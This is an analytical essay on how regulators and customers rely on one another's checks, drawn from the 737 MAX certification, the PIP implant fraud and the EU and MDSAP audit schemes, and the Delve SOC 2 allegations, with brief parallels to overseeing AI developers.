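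Boeing had better access to information about the MAX than anyone else. But EASA concluded that the company overlooked the danger of relying on one sensor because of weaknesses in its safety assessment and in how it tested its assumptions about crews. By the auditors' tests, this was mainly a failure of competence.

The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew the aircraft well, and authorities around the world delegate work partly to gain such expertise. But these employees were judging their own employer's design, and JATR heard of signs that they had come under undue pressure. *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* (2021), by Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities, quotes a US House of Representatives committee's finding that Boeing's arrangement "creates inherent conflicts of interest". The main weakness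 was therefore objectivity. Canada's transport minister said that Transport Canada selects the company employees who act for it, whereas Boeing could choose those who acted for the FAA.

Close supervision by the FAA might have made up for this, but JATR found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and could not independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but had received the information in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The passage on MCAS was removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board responsible for training did not fully understand the system either. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX.

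JATR believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have required a formal analysis of MCAS. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the surfaces pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The FAA's main problem was access to information, and its shortage of expertise made this worse. It had not recognised the importance of MCAS, so it could hardly be expected to re-perform an analysis of it.

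### What foreign authorities saw before the crashes

EASA's first review focused on the main novelties it had heard about and on differences between European and American rules. It looked closely at the engines, the cockpit displays, cybersecurity and the new electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wings), but not at MCAS, because nobody had adequately described that system to it as new or critical. When EASA investigated MCAS after the crashes, it "had to start from very basic principles".

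Transport Canada asked about MCAS in 2016. David Turnbull, its director of aircraft certification, told a hearing recorded in the Standing Committee's *Evidence* (2020) that Transport Canada had not received a full explanation, but that the answer had satisfied it at the time. An engineer from an engine manufacturer told the same inquiry that a foreign authority is looking for "a needle in a haystack" unless the manufacturer or home authority has identified a risk.

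Canadian test pilots also flew the MAX in November 2016, and they had doubts about a test of how it behaved in a stall, when the wings lose lift. In Boeing and the FAA's technique, the pilot stopped pulling back further once the controls stiffened. The Canadians thought this might not meet the US rule. They asked about it in a "concern paper" in May 2017, but Transport Canada approved the aircraft in June with that paper and another still open. It wrote that this was to avoid delaying deliveries to Canadian airlines.

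Turnbull denied that Transport Canada had ignored a warning. He told the committee that the pilots were asking in the paper about Boeing's test method, not about the problems that caused the accidents. He seems to be right about that, since the pilots had not discovered what MCAS would do if its sensor failed. But the answer to their question would help to classify the system that lowered the nose in a stall, and so determine how reliable that system had to be. JATR later questioned the same technique. It thought that MCAS probably lowered the nose in these tests, and that a single failure could activate it, contrary to guidance that might apply. Someone who pursued the Canadian pilots' question far enough could therefore have found the fault.

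The FAA, EASA and Transport Canada jointly evaluated training for the MAX in 2016 and 2017. ANAC separately compared the MAX with earlier 737s, and ANAC (2019) reports that it required evidence of MCAS training before the aircraft could enter service in Brazil. ANAC had thus picked out a function that EASA had not known was important. ANAC did not find the fault, but if the authorities had compared their findings, its requirement would have been a good reason to ask what MCAS could do.

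The foreign authorities mainly lacked information. They repeated some tests, but none of how MCAS behaved with a false sensor reading. Transport Canada had a delivery date in mind when it left its questions open. Its officials told the committee that such dates affect their priorities but do not determine their decisions.

Authorities continued to rely on the FAA after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault, and EASA adopted it the same day. The FAA also estimated that, without further action, the MAX fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years. According to the Canadian committee, Transport Canada received the findings of this analysis but did not request the details until after the second crash. It did go further than the FAA on training by making pilots memorise all five steps of the emergency procedure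 instead of two. No country grounded the MAX before the second crash. After that crash, Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft a few hours before the FAA acted. It did so because satellite tracking data, which came from a private company rather than Boeing or the FAA, showed similarities between the two flights.

### Separate reviews before the MAX returned

In September 2019 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, predicted that authorities would want "a second opinion" once the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) quotes him as saying, "It was not like this a year ago." He later admitted that EASA had been "not doing enough" to assess US aircraft independently, according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*.

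This time EASA assigned around 20 experts for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They discovered that damage to one bundle of wires could also make the stabiliser move uncontrollably, a risk that existing wiring rules should have eliminated. EASA's first review had covered how Boeing applied those rules and how crews would deal with unreliable airspeed readings, but simulator sessions now confirmed that the airspeed procedure overloaded crews. In other simulator tests, EASA's pilots got results that differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA had chosen the right areas to examine in its first review, but it found these problems only when it examined the design and procedures in more depth.

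Transport Canada itself found that the simulators airlines used for training could not reproduce the emergency that pilots were supposed to practise. It also found that no one had tested the aircraft with MCAS and the related trim system switched off. It pressed the FAA to have that test done, and the aircraft proved quite controllable.

In Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX*, Ky said EASA had carried out its own tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us". EASA's report discloses that, as a small exception, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator. This disclosure lets readers see which conclusion depends on someone else's tests. EASA planned to finish the work later.

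The FAA cleared the modified MAX on 18 November 2020. AVweb's *Brazil Clears 737 MAX For Flight* reports that about twenty specialists from Brazil's regulator, ANAC, had been helping to analyse the changes since April 2019, and that Brazil then adopted the FAA's directive. Canada and EASA each added requirements. When EASA approved the aircraft on 27 January 2021, China was the last major authority still to decide, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

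### The loss of trust

The crashes also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the MAX. GAO interviewed 14 aviation manufacturers and trade groups about getting US products approved abroad. Twelve said the crashes had reduced foreign authorities' trust in FAA certificates, which led to closer scrutiny and more requests for information. The loss of trust was most evident on questions of how pilots use the controls and how they are assumed to respond to emergencies, the areas in which the MAX had failed. Some interviewees said they could no longer predict how long an approval would take.

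The crashes were not the only reason. Thirteen of the 14 said American and foreign rules had become less alike, and 11 reported more requests for information about new or complex technology. GAO had heard similar complaints in 2015, before the MAX entered service. One manufacturer waited 15 months for a foreign approval after the FAA certified its aircraft in 2018, and paid penalties for late deliveries. It blamed the delay on staff turnover at the foreign authority and disagreements about the rules.

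The sample was small and not representative, and the people in it had an interest in quick approvals. EASA and the Chinese and British authorities declined to take part in GAO's review. But FAA officials confirmed that some authorities were asking for more data and tests, so the direction of the change is fairly clear, though its size is unclear because the FAA's systems did not count these requests.

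GAO recommended that the FAA set measurable goals for the process, choose ways to track progress, use the results to decide on improvements, and draw up a timetable. The FAA agreed, and had already improved its records and signed new cooperation plans with Brazil, Canada and the EU in fiscal year 2023. The agreements GAO studied also provide for authorities to audit samples of each other's certification work, but FAA officials said these audits were still at an early stage. An authority that regularly audited another's work would have better grounds for deciding how much to trust the other's certificates.

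### The case for continuing to rely on each other

Aviation authorities had long relied on each other's work, and over that time the safety record was very good. JATR's chair noted that the worldwide average over five years was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and gave FAA certification much of the credit. Better training and maintenance presumably contributed too, and a good average can hide a rare but serious weakness. Still, it would be hard to argue from this record that authorities should stop using each other's work.

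Full duplication would also take a huge amount of work. Transport Canada spent about 160,000 hours certifying the C Series, a Canadian airliner, which is roughly 100 years of work for one person at 1,600 hours a year. By November 2020 it had spent about 15,000 hours reviewing the changes to the MAX alone. US companies submitted almost 4,000 applications for foreign approval between 2019 and 2021. Most products are much simpler than an airliner, but no authority could certify them all from scratch. Turnbull added that if every authority interpreted the same rule differently, a manufacturer would in effect have to recertify its aircraft each time one of them asked a new question.

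Four complete reviews might still have missed the fault, because all the authorities depended on the same inadequate documents from Boeing about MCAS and used the same approach to modified aircraft. The later reviews found new problems because the authorities ran their own simulator sessions and flight tests, and because the aircraft could not be approved until they had their answers.

Three weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA and Transport Canada signed a plan to move towards accepting each other's certificates with little or no technical review. Turnbull said the plan was not meant for large airliners. He still objected to its ultimate goal, because Canada would "lose the ability to calibrate" its decisions. The parliamentary committee recommended that Transport Canada do more technical assessment of FAA-certified aircraft and withhold approval until all significant concerns were fully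 addressed. Canada could follow both recommendations without spending another 160,000 hours on every foreign airliner.

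## Medical devices: one certificate for all of Europe, one audit for five regulators

Foreign aviation authorities could examine the 737 MAX themselves before they let it fly, but health authorities in the European Union had no such step for breast implants. A manufacturer needed a certificate from a notified body, a usually private certification company that one member state had approved for this work. With that certificate, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on its implants and sell them in every member state. The manufacturer also chose and paid the notified body.

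Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in southern France, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. From about 2001 to March 2010, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in the approved design. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* puts the number of women affected worldwide in the hundreds of thousands. Common estimates are 300,000 to 400,000 in about 65 countries.

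Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits in a different way. Under their Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), all five can use one audit of a factory. But they supervise the auditors together and receive the full reports, and each regulator makes its own decisions.

### How PIP passed its audits

TÜV Rheinland's main task was to audit PIP's quality system, the procedures a company uses to design, make and check its products. It also reviewed the design documents for the implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants themselves examined.

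PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. PIP still made some implants with the approved gel, so it could also show the auditors a genuine supplier.

The EU directive in force at the time allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test products, but did not require them to do either. TÜV Rheinland did not ask for PIP's invoices or take an implant to a laboratory, though it could have done both.

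Made-up figures can illustrate why eight visits gave so little protection. Suppose an announced visit has a 2% chance of exposing the fraud, because staff have time to hide the evidence, and an unannounced visit has a 50% chance. If the visits are independent, eight announced visits have a 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15% chance of exposing it, far less than the 50% chance from one unannounced visit. Even 15% is too high, because the preparations that defeat one announced visit will probably defeat the next.

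Testing the implants would have been even more effective. If half of them contained the wrong gel, a laboratory that could tell the gels apart would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one bad implant among five chosen at random (1 − 0.5⁵). The sample would have had to come from hospitals or finished stock, because PIP could have picked five good implants if asked to supply them.

### How the fraud came to light

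Physicians began reporting unusually high rupture rates in 2007, according to *Poly Implant Prothèse silicone breast implants*. *Skin deep* recounts that Britain's device regulator also received many complaints about early ruptures. In France, the ruptures led inspectors to visit the factory more often, and they discovered that the gel was not medical grade. *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse* dates the French regulator's public alert to 29 March 2010. By then PIP had been using the industrial gel for about nine years.

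Investigators also found that the implants' shells were of poor quality. In 2012, a British expert group found high levels of certain silicone compounds in the gel, but no sign that they damaged cells or genes. The implants did have a higher risk of rupture, however, and several countries advised women to consider having them removed.

The information that could have exposed PIP earlier was scattered. TÜV Rheinland had its audit reports, and German authorities supervised TÜV Rheinland. The factory was in France, and the surgeons who saw the ruptures worked all over the world. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made its saline implants. That letter would have given a notified body good reason to make an unannounced visit, even though it did not concern the silicone gel.

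### Was the certifier liable?

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that TÜV Rheinland could have detected the fraud by reviewing business records, making unannounced visits and testing products, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. German courts dismissed her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required of a notified body, according to the law firm CMS.

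The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 16 February 2017 that notified bodies had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. They did have to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. A notified body therefore had no duty to look for fraud if the company had hidden it well enough to leave no such evidence.

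The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients. But Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court left each country's courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from those bodies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) questioned whether the ruling had increased uncertainty, since national courts would apply different rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017.

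French courts took longer to settle on an answer. A commercial court in Toulon ruled in 2013 that TÜV Rheinland was liable whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, but France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The certificate was valid in both countries, but a woman's chance of compensation from the firm that issued it depended on where she sued.

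Liability gives a certifier a reason to check more carefully, particularly when the people who depend on its work neither choose nor pay it. It could also drive certifiers out of the market if they have to pay for frauds they could not reasonably have found. That risk is greater under the Toulon court's approach than under a negligence test.

### Tighter rules, and a plan to relax them

The scandal changed European practice before the court cases had ended. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without notice at least once every three years and test products. New rules also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help the national authority examine a notified body. These assessments gave other countries some say in how a notified body is supervised, since weak supervision in one country can harm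 patients in all the others.

A new Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. Mezher (2017) says in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced these revisions.

Few notified bodies had qualified when the stricter regime began, and manufacturers had to wait for certificates. The EU feared shortages, so it extended its deadlines for existing devices, some of them to the end of 2028. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices other than laboratory tests.

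That month the European Commission proposed to relax the rules. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), notified bodies would make unannounced visits only when they had a specific reason ("for-cause"). They could replace visits with remote audits, and audit a manufacturer every two years instead of every year if it had no safety problems. They would also stop routinely sampling the technical files of lower- and medium-risk devices after certification. The Commission estimates that its simplifications would save more than €3 billion a year.

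Joint teams from the Commission and member states would also take part in monitoring the notified bodies at least every two years, and the full reassessment every five years would end. These joint checks would therefore become more frequent, even though the notified bodies would check factories less.

Industry supports the change. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, argues that fewer repetitive checks would free regulators and notified bodies to focus on devices that raise concerns. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, companies and others had complained that yearly sampling of technical files created work without obvious safety gains. But 260 of the 427 responses to the Commission's call for evidence came from businesses and their associations, and only one came from a consumer organisation.

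In an open letter described in the TÜV-Verband's announcement *Medizinprodukte*, notified bodies warn that the plan would greatly lower the safety of medical devices. Joachim Bühler, managing director of the TÜV-Verband, the trade association of Germany's TÜV firms, added that defects would often come to light only after someone had become suspicious or patients had been harmed. According to the same announcement, the plan also endangers notified bodies' finances. Notified bodies have a commercial interest in doing more audits, but Bühler's warning fits the PIP case. A for-cause rule would probably have led to an unannounced visit in 2007 at the earliest, about six years after PIP started using the industrial gel.

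*Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, offers a compromise in which the frequency of audits, including unannounced ones, depends on risk. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that notified bodies could reduce their checks three years after certification and again at six years if no problems had appeared, and could increase them immediately if any did. PIP might have earned a reduction under this plan, since its record looked good until the ruptures increased. Some unannounced visits therefore need to be random, even at companies with good records.

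The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and kept most of the Commission's plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband again warned that there would be too few independent checks. The UK government expects the EU to adopt the final law in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*.

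Britain accepts devices with a CE mark without further checks until June 2030, and in February 2026 it began consulting on whether to do so indefinitely. The government acknowledges that the EU's changes could then affect British patients too. A country with such an arrangement relies on the other side's future checks, even if the other side drops some of those it makes now.

### How one audit serves five regulators

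Before MDSAP, a company selling in all five member countries could face a separate audit for each, which MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP Audit* calls an "exhausting audit calendar". The regulators started a pilot in 2014 and made the programme permanent in 2017.

An MDSAP auditor reviews a company's main activities in a set order, starting with management and ending with purchasing. Accident reporting comes before design and production. For each activity, the auditor first checks whether the company meets ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and then whether it meets any requirements that individual countries add. For example, all five countries require companies to report serious accidents, but their deadlines differ, so the auditor checks each deadline separately.

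The audit must cover every member country where a company sells, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL, so the company can't leave out a country whose rules it finds inconvenient. This helps prevent the race to the lowest common standard that can weaken shared evaluations. The audit's format, a common core with additions for each jurisdiction, might also suit overlapping AI laws.

The auditor grades each failure to meet a requirement from 1 to 5. Under the programme's original grading rules, a first failure in an area that directly affects the product, such as purchasing, gets a 3, and a repeated failure gets a 4. The auditor adds a point if the company has no written procedure and another if it has released defective devices. For a first failure, a company that has never written down how it checks incoming silicone and has sold implants filled with the wrong kind would get 3 + 1 + 1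 = 5.

The auditing organisation must alert the regulators within five working days of a grade 5 finding, a risk to public health or any sign of fraud. The regulators therefore learn of serious problems without waiting for the full report.

The grades also make audits easier to compare. A regulator that receives hundreds of reports can see whether one auditing organisation gives far fewer 4s and 5s than others that audit similar factories. The regulator would then have a reason to check that organisation first, though the difference wouldn't prove it was too lenient.

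### Who checks the auditors

Most of the auditing organisations are private certification companies, and each manufacturer hires its own, just as PIP hired TÜV Rheinland. Several are also notified bodies in Europe, and TÜV Rheinland's North American company is an MDSAP auditor. The conflict of interest is therefore much the same as in Europe, and the programme relies on supervision to limit it.

The five regulators decide together whether to recognise an auditing organisation. Their assessors examine its procedures, records, and rules on competence and conflicts of interest. They also go along on some of its audits to watch its staff work. The assessors repeat these checks after recognition, which the regulators can withdraw.

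A witnessed audit is good evidence of competence, because the assessor can see whether the auditor asks the right questions and follows up weak answers. It is weaker evidence of how the auditor behaves at other times, since people tend to be more careful when they are watched. The regulators can partly make up for this by reading reports from unwitnessed audits or by inspecting the same factory afterwards.

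The regulators receive the whole audit report as well as the certificate. This makes cascaded reliance less likely, because each regulator's staff can, if they choose, read the findings behind the conclusion instead of accepting another regulator's decision.

### How far each country relies on the audit

An MDSAP certificate shows that a company has passed the audit. It does not permit the company to sell anything, and each regulator decides what to do with the result. *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, by DNV, one of the auditing organisations, lists the national rules that the audit covers.

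| Country | National rules covered by the audit | How the regulator uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Medical device regulations of 2002 | As evidence for market approval, sometimes in place of its own audit |
| Brazil | Good-manufacturing rules of 2022 | In place of its own factory inspection before it certifies a manufacturer |
| Canada | Medical Devices Regulations | As a condition of a licence for all but the lowest-risk devices |
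| Japan | Ministerial Ordinance 169 | To shorten or skip some of its own factory inspections |
| United States | Quality Management System Regulation | In place of routine inspections |

Canada relies on the programme most, because it has made participation compulsory, but it still reviews safety evidence for higher-risk devices itself. The FDA also decides separately whether to approve a product, and it can still send its own inspectors to a factory for cause. For example, it can do so if a surgeon reports a cluster of ruptures, even if the factory has just passed an MDSAP audit.

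Canada may soon not be the only country that requires manufacturers to take part. *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026) discusses the possibility that Brazil will require it of foreign manufacturers. Argentina, Israel, Kenya and South Korea are among the affiliate members, which can use the programme's results without belonging to its governing council. The EU, Britain and Singapore are observers, and the Commission's proposal would promote European cooperation with MDSAP.

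Wider use of shared audits would save effort, but a mistake in one would do more harm. The same firm may already audit a factory for its CE mark and for MDSAP, sometimes in one visit. A regulator that saw both certificates might think two independent checks had agreed, when the same auditor could have missed the same problem in both.

The five countries' rules have also become more alike. The US regulation has incorporated ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026, and *MDSAP in 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that the programme revised its audit approach the same month. Auditors now have fewer national differences to check. But a weakness in ISO 13485 would affect all the countries that use it, even if they went back to separate audits.

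### Is the programme working?

Participation grew slowly at first. Halfway through the pilot, 45 manufacturers had joined, against a target of 330, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. Citeline's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational* reports 158 participating sites at the end of 2016.

The number then rose from 229 in early 2017 to 6,459 by the third quarter of 2022, according to the FDA's Mark Abdoo. Levy and his co-authors give 7,060 for 2024 and 7,357 for June 2025. Canada's requirement probably explains much of the early growth, since it applied in full from 2019 and companies that ignored it would have lost their Canadian licences. Manufacturers therefore either find the programme worth joining or can't avoid it, but the numbers are little evidence of how good the audits are.

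Abdoo said the pilot's answer to whether one audit could satisfy several regulators was "a resounding yes". Health Canada's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* (2018) goes further, saying the programme ensures that devices meet higher quality standards. Both statements come from regulators that run the programme, and an audit of procedures cannot ensure that every device is good.

A better test would compare MDSAP auditors' findings with those of a regulator's own inspectors at the same factories soon afterwards, and count the serious findings the auditors had missed. The regulators would choose the factories at random, because for-cause inspections concentrate on places where something has already gone wrong. This is re-performance, and regulators could do it without the auditing organisations' permission because they kept their power to inspect.

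It is also unclear whether MDSAP would have caught PIP. Its auditors normally announce their visits and come without notice mainly after serious findings, so PIP's staff could have hidden the industrial gel from them too. The programme's advantage is that more regulators can learn of a suspicion. If the FDA's inspection in 2000 had been an MDSAP audit with serious findings, the other four regulators would have received the report.

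### What a sound quality system shows about the product

Both schemes mainly certify a manufacturer's quality system. This makes sense because testing an implant often destroys it, so nobody can test every one that goes into a patient. An auditor who finds that a factory controls its materials, trains its staff and investigates complaints has learned something about thousands of implants, including ones the factory has not yet made.

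A quality-system auditor has to assume that the approved design is safe and that the company follows its procedures when no auditor is there. The second assumption was false for PIP, which had an approved design and procedures that looked adequate, but made many implants that did not match the design. A quality-system audit is good at finding carelessness, which leaves gaps in a company's records, but much worse at finding fraud by people who know which records the auditor will ask for.

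An audit of an AI developer's safety procedures has the same limits. It can show whether the developer tests its models before release, who can stop a launch and how staff handle reports of problems. But an overseer needs an evaluation of the model itself to find out whether it can break into corporate networks, just as a health authority would have needed a laboratory test of the implants.

The evaluation can still mislead if the developer chooses which version of the model to supply. Testing the released model through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer, would show whether customers are getting a model that behaves like the one in the report. This is much like testing an implant taken from a hospital shelf.

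## SOC 2 reports and Delve: one security report read by many customers

The regulators who share MDSAP audits supervise the auditors together. Businesses that buy software also rely on shared reports about their suppliers, but nobody coordinates these businesses. Suppose a hospital wants to store patient notes with a software company. The hospital and the company's several hundred other customers all need to know whether the company protects their data. The company can't let all of them send inspectors, so it hires an accounting firm to examine its security once and gives every customer the resulting SOC 2 report.

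SOC (System and Organization Controls) examinations date from 2011 and follow standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains the two most common types. SOC 1 covers a supplier's controls (procedures and safeguards) that could affect its customers' financial accounts, while SOC 2 covers those that protect customers' data and keep the supplier's systems working.

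The idea comes from financial auditing. If a company pays a contractor to run its payroll, the company's auditor needs evidence about the contractor's controls. ISA 402, the international standard for this situation, lets the company's auditor use another auditor's report on the contractor. The company's auditor must first assess the other auditor and the report, much as with the one-to-many sustainability reports. But customers' security or purchasing departments are the usual readers of SOC 2 reports, and no auditing standard requires them to make these checks.

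### What makes the report reusable

The accounting firm does not know how each customer will use the report, so the report needs enough detail for customers to judge whether it suits their use. The hospital would need to read six things in particular.

A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but many cover only security. Each report is also limited to a particular system, which may not be the product the hospital is buying.

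**Period.** A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months. If that period ended in September and the hospital signs its contract in March, the report doesn't cover the six months in between.

The company might promise to close departing employees' accounts within a day. The accountant could pick 25 people who left and check when the company closed their accounts. The report describes this test and its results, so the hospital can decide whether the test was good enough.

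**Exceptions.** If two of the 25 kept their access for a week, the accountant lists them as exceptions but may still give a favourable opinion overall. A hospital that reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions.

**Excluded subcontractors.** The software company probably rents its servers from a cloud provider, and its report may leave out the provider's controls. If it does, the hospital needs separate evidence, such as the provider's own SOC 2 report.

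**The customer must operate some controls.** The software company cannot know that a nurse has left the hospital, so the hospital has to close the nurse's account. If it doesn't, patient notes are exposed even though everything in the report is correct.

An AI evaluation meant for several overseers could follow the format of a SOC 2 report. It would list the model version, the test dates, the tasks and results, any runs that went wrong, the components not covered, and the restrictions that deployers must apply.

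A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as a Journal of Accountancy podcast emphasised in April 2026. But many buyers treat it as one and ask only whether a supplier has a report.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 examinations and similar audits. It has more than 1,700 customers, by its own count, and has connected many of them with audit firms. On 18 March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve of fraud, according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*. The writer claimed to work for a Delve client and to have investigated with people from other clients.

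DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company gave clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance. Audit firms then allegedly signed them without proper checks, although auditors are supposed to design the tests and reach the conclusions independently.

Most of the evidence came from a Delve spreadsheet that was publicly accessible in December 2025 and linked to draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same odd sentence about cloud infrastructure in 493 of them. Some drafts contained test results and a favourable conclusion before the client had described its system or signed anything.

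DeepDelver also compared 322 public "trust pages", on which Delve's clients list their security controls for customers. Of these, 321 had an identical list of 51 controls. DeepDelver's own company could publish such a page before it had done any work. DeepDelver says the company's final report described daily backups and regular board meetings that did not exist.

The identical lists are fairly weak evidence, because companies with similar software may well choose the same controls. Identical test results are much harder to explain. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor concluded that nobody could test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If each company independently had just a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none did would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. All 259 reports also had the same grammatical error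 in the conclusion on security incidents.

These were drafts, however, and an auditor could start from a template with sample results and replace them after doing the tests. DeepDelver says the final reports matched the drafts wherever the two were compared, but shows this in detail for only a few companies.

### Delve's reply and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. According to Delve, its board minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit, and similar wording is normal because many companies use the same controls. Delve also says that licensed auditors test the controls independently after customers receive a draft, and that only the auditors issue final reports.

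Both sides therefore agree that Delve's customers received drafts based on templates, but disagree about whether the auditors then did any real testing. The auditors' working papers could settle this, since they should show which employees, devices and records each auditor examined.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that interacted with audits. Delve also offered free repeat audits. These changes suggest that Delve saw problems in its process, but they aren't an admission of fraud.

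Kaushik blamed the accusations on an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen data. This might be evidence about DeepDelver's motives, and a hostile source could have selected or altered files. But Kaushik also described the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own, so both sides agree that it exists.

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The removal is not a finding of fraud, because an investor can drop a company for many reasons. Chio (2026) acknowledged in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations were still unproven on 21 May 2026.

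The AICPA responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. It told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, they may need to compare several reports, often about five. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests can fail the review. The AICPA also planned to contact reviewers from 1 June 2026 and have experts recheck some of their conclusions.

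### Which checks could have exposed the alleged faults?

A customer could have found some of the alleged faults by comparing parts of a single report. DeepDelver says that in every Type II report from Delve's usual auditor, the company claimed to meet criteria in all five categories, although the auditor's tests covered only security. The reports also listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, but the result beside it was about the absence of security incidents and did not mention insurance. A more careful forger would have avoided both mistakes, so a consistent report is only modest evidence that someone did the tests.

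Comparing reports would have exposed the repetition almost immediately. A month before the scandal, Terry O'Brien, a director at an audit firm, said in the *Journal of Accountancy* that any five reports from some providers were "all exactly the same". But the reports are confidential and meant for a limited group of readers, so a hospital with only one supplier that uses Delve has nothing to compare. A bank with hundreds of suppliers might have a dozen such reports. It should mainly compare their results, since identical controls can have an innocent explanation.

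Checking the auditor's standing takes little effort, but it would probably have caught less. A customer can look up the firm's licence and ask for its latest peer review. Since a 2017 change in the law, New York has required every firm that does this work to undergo peer review (NYSED, 2026). But a firm can hold a valid licence and still sign reports without reading them, and a peer reviewer who opens one file may not see that the next is identical. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests also asking whether the auditor has business ties to the software vendor and how many clients it examines each year. If two accountants sign a thousand reports a year, they can't have done much testing for each.

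A good auditor might not have helped either. DeepDelver describes one Delve client whose report came from a reputable firm that appeared to have done its own tests. The client's description of its system still included standard claims about security measures that the firm had not tested. DeepDelver suspects that Delve misled the auditor. To spot the untested claims, a customer would have had to notice which claims had a test beside them.

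Repeating a test would have been the most direct check. Finding errors this way can take a lot of work when they are rare, but the alleged faults were widespread. DeepDelver says that more than half of the controls on its company's trust page did not exist. If, for example, 26 of 51 listed controls were missing, a customer who asked for proof of five chosen at random would have had about a 98% chance of picking at least one missing control.

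The customer would also have to ask for proof that is hard to invent. Board minutes are easy to write afterwards, but a live demonstration of an administrator remotely locking a lost laptop is harder to fake. DeepDelver's company could not have given one, because it had no system for managing laptops centrally. Some of its prospective customers did ask for evidence, including the report of a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired security experts) that had never taken place, and DeepDelver says the company lost several deals as a result.

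### Why many readers may not include a careful one

According to DeepDelver, other customers never opened the report and just recorded that they had it. DeepDelver's own company had doubts about Delve but chose it anyway, because Delve's salespeople kept naming well-known clients and the company assumed those clients had good reasons for their choice. If those clients had reasoned the same way, a long customer list would show only that many companies had trusted one another.

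Even a customer that weighs costs carefully may leave the checking to others. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a report is false, and each customer that relies on a false report loses $200,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 per customer. Anyone can check the report for $2,000, and a customer that finds a fault warns everyone else. If the report had only one customer, that customer would certainly check it, because the check costs less than the expected loss.

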